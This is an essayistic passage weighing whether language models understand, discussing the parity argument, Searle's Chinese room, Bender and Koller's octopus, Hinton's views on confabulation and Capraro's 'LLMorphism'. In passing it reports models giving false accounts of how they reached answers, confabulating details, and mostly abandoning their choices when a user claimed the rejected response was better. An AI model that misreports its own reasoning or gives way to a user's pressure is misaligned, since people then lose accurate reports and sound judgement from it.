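However heavily we discount a machine's correct answers, some still count, including the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. Writers who agree that people share many of the machines' failings draw different conclusions. Some say that machines understand, or are intelligent. Others say that people don't really understand either. The most cautious say only that one objection to machine understanding has failed. Going further requires a premise that the parity argument does not include.

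### Judging machines as we judge other people

In a passage of their *Nature* paper that Daily Nous reproduces, Chen and colleagues write that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and grow more confident as the evidence accumulates. They propose to judge machines the same way.

Most of their replies to critics follow from this rule. They answer the objection that language models have no model of the world by saying that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen in different circumstances. They answer the objection that models have no body by pointing out that people would credit an alien with intelligence even if it communicated only by radio. When critics object that models state falsehoods, they answer, as Johnson reports, that people have false memories and cognitive biases and still make important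 contributions.

That last answer is the parity argument, and by itself it only removes an objection. To reach their conclusion, they also have to assume that good performance is as strong a sign of intelligence in a machine as in a person.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects this assumption in a comment on Daily Nous. In a grocery store, he can usually tell at a glance whether something grew. If he learned that many people were making fake fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. In the same way, he argues, it matters whether an answer came from a human brain without the help of a phone. He calls this taking account of all the evidence, not bias. Another reader asked whether any performance could persuade him that a very different kind of system was intelligent. He said that output alone never could, because a look-up table could produce the same thing.

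Maudlin is right that the origin of an answer matters, just as it matters to an examiner whether a student had the textbook open. But a shopper who suspects that an apple is fake can cut it open, taste it and plant the pips. Similarly, we can ask a model new questions and experiment on its internal workings, and each test it passes leaves fewer ways in which it could be a fake. The look-up table shows that output does not guarantee intelligence, but nobody could build such a table, so it does not show that output is weak evidence about machines that exist.

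*AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* (Vannacci, 2026), argues that people and language models differ in how much we know about their mechanisms. Nobody can fully explain how people produce intelligent behaviour, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this explains what the models do, so there is no need to credit them with understanding. He would accept that a machine was intelligent only if its known mechanism could not account for its behaviour. By that test, though, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. A complete account of a mechanic's neurons would presumably explain how she diagnoses an engine, but nobody would conclude from it that she had never understood engines.

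Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that different processes can produce similar behaviour. In the 1960s psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds went on to sort photographs they had never seen, which hardly shows that they could reason about people. More tellingly, people and language models often gave a news source the same rating, but people held back when the evidence was thin, while the models tended to give confident verdicts. This counts against the models' understanding, because someone who grasps what evidence shows will notice when there is too little of it. The three writers were also unimpressed by the mathematics problems that models had solved by early 2026, some of which may have stayed open only because few people had tried them. That objection does not apply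 to the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved later in 2026 after mathematicians had been trying since 1859.

Other critics attack the definition. The *Nature* paper starts from the informal idea that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can. The philosopher Edward Feser, in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, replies that this is circular if a cognitive task means one that requires intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad because a good imitation would satisfy it, just as a miner cannot prove he has found gold instead of pyrite by defining gold as a yellow metal. Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He holds that we already know computers lack this capacity because their methods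 can only imitate it, just as we know that stage magicians' methods can only imitate magic.

A loose definition indeed cannot settle the dispute. The comparison with magicians is less convincing, because imitating some things amounts to doing them. John Searle observed that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, but a computer simulation of someone adding 36 and 59 produces a real sum. Reasoning from one proposition to another seems more like addition than like a storm. Feser can still say that the propositions mean nothing to the machine, but that is a claim about meaning that he would have to establish separately.

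The philosopher P. D. Magnus thinks the problem lies in asking whether machines have human-level intelligence. In *Turing cycles*, he describes such intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so machines have it in one sense and lack it in another. The same is true of understanding in general, but this matters less if we ask about one subject at a time. For example, we can find out whether a model understands circuits without deciding whether it is intelligent.

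Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, reaches a conclusion close to that of the *Nature* paper by a different argument. He argues that thinking and understanding depend mostly on qualities other than consciousness, and that current models seem to have those qualities. He adds that the choice of words matters because people who deny that machines can think usually go on to predict that machines will fail whenever they must extend a line of reasoning to a case they have not seen. Researchers can test that prediction, and the newest models' results on shuffled alphabets and unsolved mathematics problems count heavily against it.

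### Hinton and John Dean's memory

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, treats one of the models' failings, confabulation, as a sign that they resemble us. A model stores connection strengths instead of sentences, so it has to construct whatever it recalls. In remarks that Gary Marcus transcribes in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, Hinton says that confabulations "are exactly what people do".

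One of Hinton's examples, according to a summary of his views called *hinton living with alien beings*, is John Dean, a White House lawyer who testified about Watergate in 1973. Dean described conversations in the Oval Office without knowing that President Nixon had recorded them. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared the testimony with the tapes. Dean had invented remarks and assigned others to the wrong people, apparently in good faith. But he was right that there had been a cover-up and that Nixon had taken part.

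Marcus replies that human errors are very different, and that people rarely make things up unless they have a disorder such as schizophrenia. The swapped photographs suggest that he underestimates how readily healthy people do it. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that the word "confabulate" does not apply to chatbots, even metaphorically. A person who confabulates is sincere, and it is unclear what sincerity would mean for a chatbot. But the parity argument depends only on whether human and chatbot errors show the same thing about understanding, whatever the errors are called.

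Dean's case suggests how to find out whether a model's confabulations reflect a lack of understanding. He filled the gaps in his memory with details that fitted what he correctly understood about the affair. A historian who misdates a treaty by a year makes a similar mistake, but one who invents a treaty to round off a paragraph does not. A model's false details are like Dean's if they fit a correct account of the subject rather than merely suiting the sentence. Until someone sorts a model's errors this way, its confabulations are evidence about how it recalls things but hardly any evidence about what it understands.

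Hinton has a better argument, based on a success. In 2023 he told On the Media, in *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, that ChatGPT had been asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, and wrote that socks have inalienable rights endowed by their manufacturer. To write that, it had to match the manufacturer with the Creator, who endows people with rights in the original. This is one example from an old model, but it is the right sort of example because there cannot have been much text about the rights of socks for the model to copy.

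He goes further in the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, where he calls large language models by far the best model we have of how people understand language. That claim is about process, but the errors people and models make on the four-card puzzle suggest that their processes at least partly differ.

The successes support a narrower conclusion than the one in *Nature*. When a particular model handles new cases that an imitator would get wrong, that is evidence that it understands the subject. The evidence would be the same if people never confabulated.

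### If nobody really understands

Rowe suggests that people may not really understand either, which extends the harsh verdict on machines to everyone. This assumes that real understanding would be free of the failings people show. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar premise in arguments about machines, that one has a mental capacity either in full or not at all, so a single significant failure proves its absence. Researchers have reasoned this way from models' failures on larger versions of logic puzzles and on altered questions about what other people believe. By the same premise, hardly anyone would have any mental capacities, since nearly everyone fails some such test.

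In the 1970s the philosopher Peter Unger argued that nothing is really flat, because every surface has some bumps, and that nobody really knows anything, because nobody can be perfectly certain. A builder who accepts the argument about flatness still has to tell a good floor from a bad one.

Teachers have to do the same with students. Some of Mazur's students could predict what would happen to the light bulbs, and others couldn't. If none of them really understood circuits, we would need another word for what the better students had, because we would still want one of them to wire a house. We could then ask whether a language model has it too, which is the question we started with.

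The evidence for the claim that nobody understands also depends on some people understanding. Erlwanger could show that Benny had misunderstood decimals only because Erlwanger understood them. Hestenes could count students' misconceptions about force only by comparing their answers with those of people who understood the concept.

Chen and colleagues mention the view that general intelligence does not exist even in people. They call it coherent and interesting, but set it aside because it has little to do with most discussion of AI. They could have given the stronger reason that it erases a distinction everyone needs.

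Milder views of human thinking avoid this problem. Hinton told On the Media that neural networks are changing our picture of a person from a deliberate reasoner into "a huge analogy machine". His claim is about how people understand, so it assumes that they do. Even if Chater were right that we improvise our reasons, an electrician who improvised hers could still know how to wire a house.

### When only the objection fails

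The cautious conclusion adds nothing to the parity argument, and simple arithmetic shows why the conclusion is sound. Suppose that 60% of people who understand a subject misreport how they reached their answers, and that 60% of people who don't understand it do the same. When we learn that someone has misreported, we multiply the odds that they understand by 0.6/0.6, which is 1, so the odds don't change. Unless there is reason to think that machines are different, a machine's false account of its method should also leave its odds unchanged. A defender who takes this as proof that the machine understands makes the same kind of mistake as a critic who takes the false account as evidence that it doesn't.

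A wrong answer to Mazur's question about light bulbs counts against anyone who gives it, even though many people do. Suppose that 10% of people who understand circuits get it wrong, along with 80% of those who do not. A wrong answer then divides the odds of understanding by eight. The cautious conclusion therefore applies to false self-explanations, and mostly to slips such as overlooking the name Moses, but not to everything that people and machines both get wrong.

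A critic can still try to argue that false self-explanations count against machines but not against people. Step 4 allows this if the critic can point to a relevant difference between the two. That difference must bear on understanding a subject, and it must be present in current systems.

### Consciousness and the Chinese room

Searle used a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) to reject Turing's reliance on the polite convention. He imagined himself in a room with an English rule book for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so it does not understand Chinese either.

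One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that we know only from behaviour that other people understand Chinese, so we should credit a computer with understanding if it performs as well. Searle answered that the problem was what he attributes to people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He said it cannot be just computation and the right output, because the room has both and nobody in it understands Chinese. He added that anyone who studies minds has to assume that they exist and can be known, as physicists do with physical objects.

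Searle was right to separate the evidence for understanding from understanding itself. But his answer is only as strong as the Chinese room thought experiment. Critics reply that he is only one component, like a circuit in a computer, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle said that if he memorised the rule book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still not understand a word. Some critics think the memorised rules would then amount to a second mind in his head that he knew nothing about. Philosophers still disagree about this after more than forty years.

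Searle's example is about what words mean, and he later tied meaning closely to consciousness. Whether a grasp of circuits also requires consciousness is a separate question. To help answer it, Masley uses Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience, and access consciousness, which means that many parts of a mind can use the same information. Understanding does seem to need something like access, since Feynman's candidate had the rule for glass but could not apply it to a book made of glass. It is harder to see why understanding needs experience, since the fire lieutenant drew on a sound grasp of fires without being aware of what he had noticed. Experience does matter for some subjects, because someone who has never had a migraine may know all about its causes and still not understand what it is like.

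Nobody knows whether current systems have experiences. Kalvapalle (2025), in *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*, reports that Hinton considers language models "quite close" to people in consciousness. His former student Nick Frosst, who co-founded an AI company, called the models "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree". A critic who relies on consciousness is therefore using a premise that nobody can yet check and that seems irrelevant to most school subjects.

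### Contact with the world beyond text

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways on separate islands. It learns from their messages to predict what each will say, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well enough, but when a bear attacks the other castaway, he asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not help, because it has never connected the words with actual sticks or bears.

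Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, list this kind of contact as the first of seven differences between human and machine judgement. They suggest that a model given a transcript might treat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark, whereas a listener would hear the threat in the speaker's voice. But that comparison is not species-fair, because a person given only the transcript would not hear the voice either.

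In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a Leiter Reports discussion of the *Nature* paper, philosophers and others offer better examples. One says that law professors have found language models deciding cases more like law students than like judges. The models learn from written judgments, which leave out some of what moves a judge. Another describes models that could draw a possum well but labelled its parts more or less at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. A reader who knew how such systems are built replied that this was probably an engineering problem that developers would solve within a few years.

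Lack of contact with something can limit how well a person understands it, though perhaps less than one would expect. Locke thought that people born blind could have no idea of colour. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups inferred that two bananas are more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. The blind participants had apparently learned more from conversation about how colour works than about which objects have which colours.

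These people had handled bananas and cars, so their cases do not show what a mind could learn from words alone. But many models now also take in images and sound, and a model that writes a program can run it and read the error messages. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that images reach a model already converted into numbers, and that the model has no body with which to explore the scene. This may well matter for understanding how to ride a bicycle, but it can hardly matter for number theory, since mathematicians do not learn about prime numbers through physical contact either.

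### Concentrating, correcting mistakes and learning

People can also stop and think. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023), admits he sometimes tries to "autocomplete" an answer when he is thinking shallowly. He believes Hinton was wrong to overlook the difference between this and logical thinking.

Someone who never gets beyond a first association will not spot errors, so the ability to get beyond it bears directly on understanding. This ability separated attentive people from GPT-2 quite well, but it separates them much less clearly from current models, which can write out steps before they answer. Qwen3-14B judged syllogisms much better when it did so, as a person might by slowing down. But models do not always correct themselves when they should. GPT-5.1, for example, hardly ever withdrew a conclusion that new information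 had undermined. Such failures count against a model's grasp of the reasoning involved, no matter how many people share them.

Learning is a clearer difference, since using a finished model does not change its weights. A model can pick up a new pattern from examples in a conversation, but it starts the next conversation without it unless the software keeps a record. David Duffy, in a comment on Daily Nous, compares this to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that damages the ability to form new memories. A mechanic with the syndrome might forget this morning's repair and still understand engines, which she learned years ago. So a system that has stopped learning may still understand a subject, but its understanding will not grow with practice.

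Critics also object that a model needs so much text, when a child learns to talk from so little. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of the finished skill, but a learner who needs a vast number of examples may be memorising cases without finding what they have in common. This is one more reason to test with unfamiliar cases.

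### Answering for one's reasons

People are accountable for the reasons they give. If a doctor says she prescribed a drug because of a patient's blood pressure, a colleague can check the reading and ask why she did not prescribe it to another patient with the same reading.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that even invented reasons can be useful. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct or custom. These tend to last because they work, so they often carry good information, but not in a form people can reason with. Someone who acts out of habit and then works out which beliefs and desires would have made the act sensible may recover some of that information.

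Suppose a cook always boils kidney beans hard before stewing them because her mother did. When a guest asks why, she says that there must be something harmful in the raw beans. This is a rationalisation, because the belief did not produce the habit. But the belief happens to be true, and the next time she uses a slow cooker, which may not get hot enough to destroy the toxin, she will know to boil the beans first. Cushman calls rationalisation a useful fiction for this reason. It is not always useful, though. A manager who rejected an applicant for resembling an old rival, and now believes that he cares deeply about experience, may have learned nothing useful.

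Only part of this concerns understanding a subject. Being liable to a lawsuit does not improve a person's understanding of circuits. But a person who feels bound to apply a reason to the next case can find out that the reason is wrong. Benny's rule for decimals troubled him only when it clashed with what he knew about adding two heights.

Current systems can do this to some extent. Shkolnikov's models nearly always kept to a choice they had made openly, as long as it stayed in the text. However, most of Wu's models usually gave way when he told them the response they had rejected was much better. A reason does little to correct a speaker who drops it as soon as a listener objects. After the conversation ends, the company, not the model, answers for what the model said. Cushman's defence of human rationalisation therefore applies to machines only to the extent that they carry their reasons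 over to new cases, and someone would have to show that they do.

### Whether the comparison belittles people

In December 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot, "and so r u". Bender, who had helped to coin the phrase, told *New York* magazine a few months later that people do this all the time. They want so badly to believe that language models are intelligent, she said, that they take themselves as the standard and then devalue it to match what the models can do. Fair Observer's *Outside The Box* also quotes her as saying that we imagine a mind behind the text when "the understanding is all on our end".

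Her complaint is fair when applied to people who conclude that nobody really understands, because they equate people with machines by lowering their estimate of human understanding. It applies less to the more cautious conclusion, which rejects one bad test of understanding without lowering that estimate. She is also partly objecting to people's motives, and a comparison made out of wishful thinking may still be accurate.

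In *LLMorphism*, Valerio Capraro (2026), who co-wrote both papers with Quattrociocchi, names the habit that worries Bender and defines it as "the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model". Fluent speech used to be a reliable sign of a human mind. Now that machines produce it too, he suggests, people may reason backwards and suppose that they themselves think as machines do. Terms such as "training data" and "hallucination" make this easier because people can readily apply them to a colleague. Capraro accepts that people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. The bias begins when someone treats these partial likenesses as an account of the whole mind.

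Capraro expects the belief to do harm. An employer who sees staff as producers of text may find it natural to replace them. A doctor who attends mainly to words may not notice that an articulate patient is visibly getting worse. But the paper reports no data, and Capraro calls these effects hypotheses. He says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what it leads to. He proposes a questionnaire to measure it, and experiments to see whether people describe human thinking differently after using a language model. He does not know whether heavy users would be more prone to the belief, or less prone because they know the machines better.

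He suspects that part of the belief is the idea that people make up all their explanations afterwards, and that this idea comes from reading too much into experiments such as Nisbett and Wilson's. The evidence supports him on that point, since Morris's home-choosers knew a good deal about their own decisions. But people can underestimate human minds without the influence of chatbots. The decision scientists who underestimated those choosers presumably got their low expectations more from decades of psychology than from language models.
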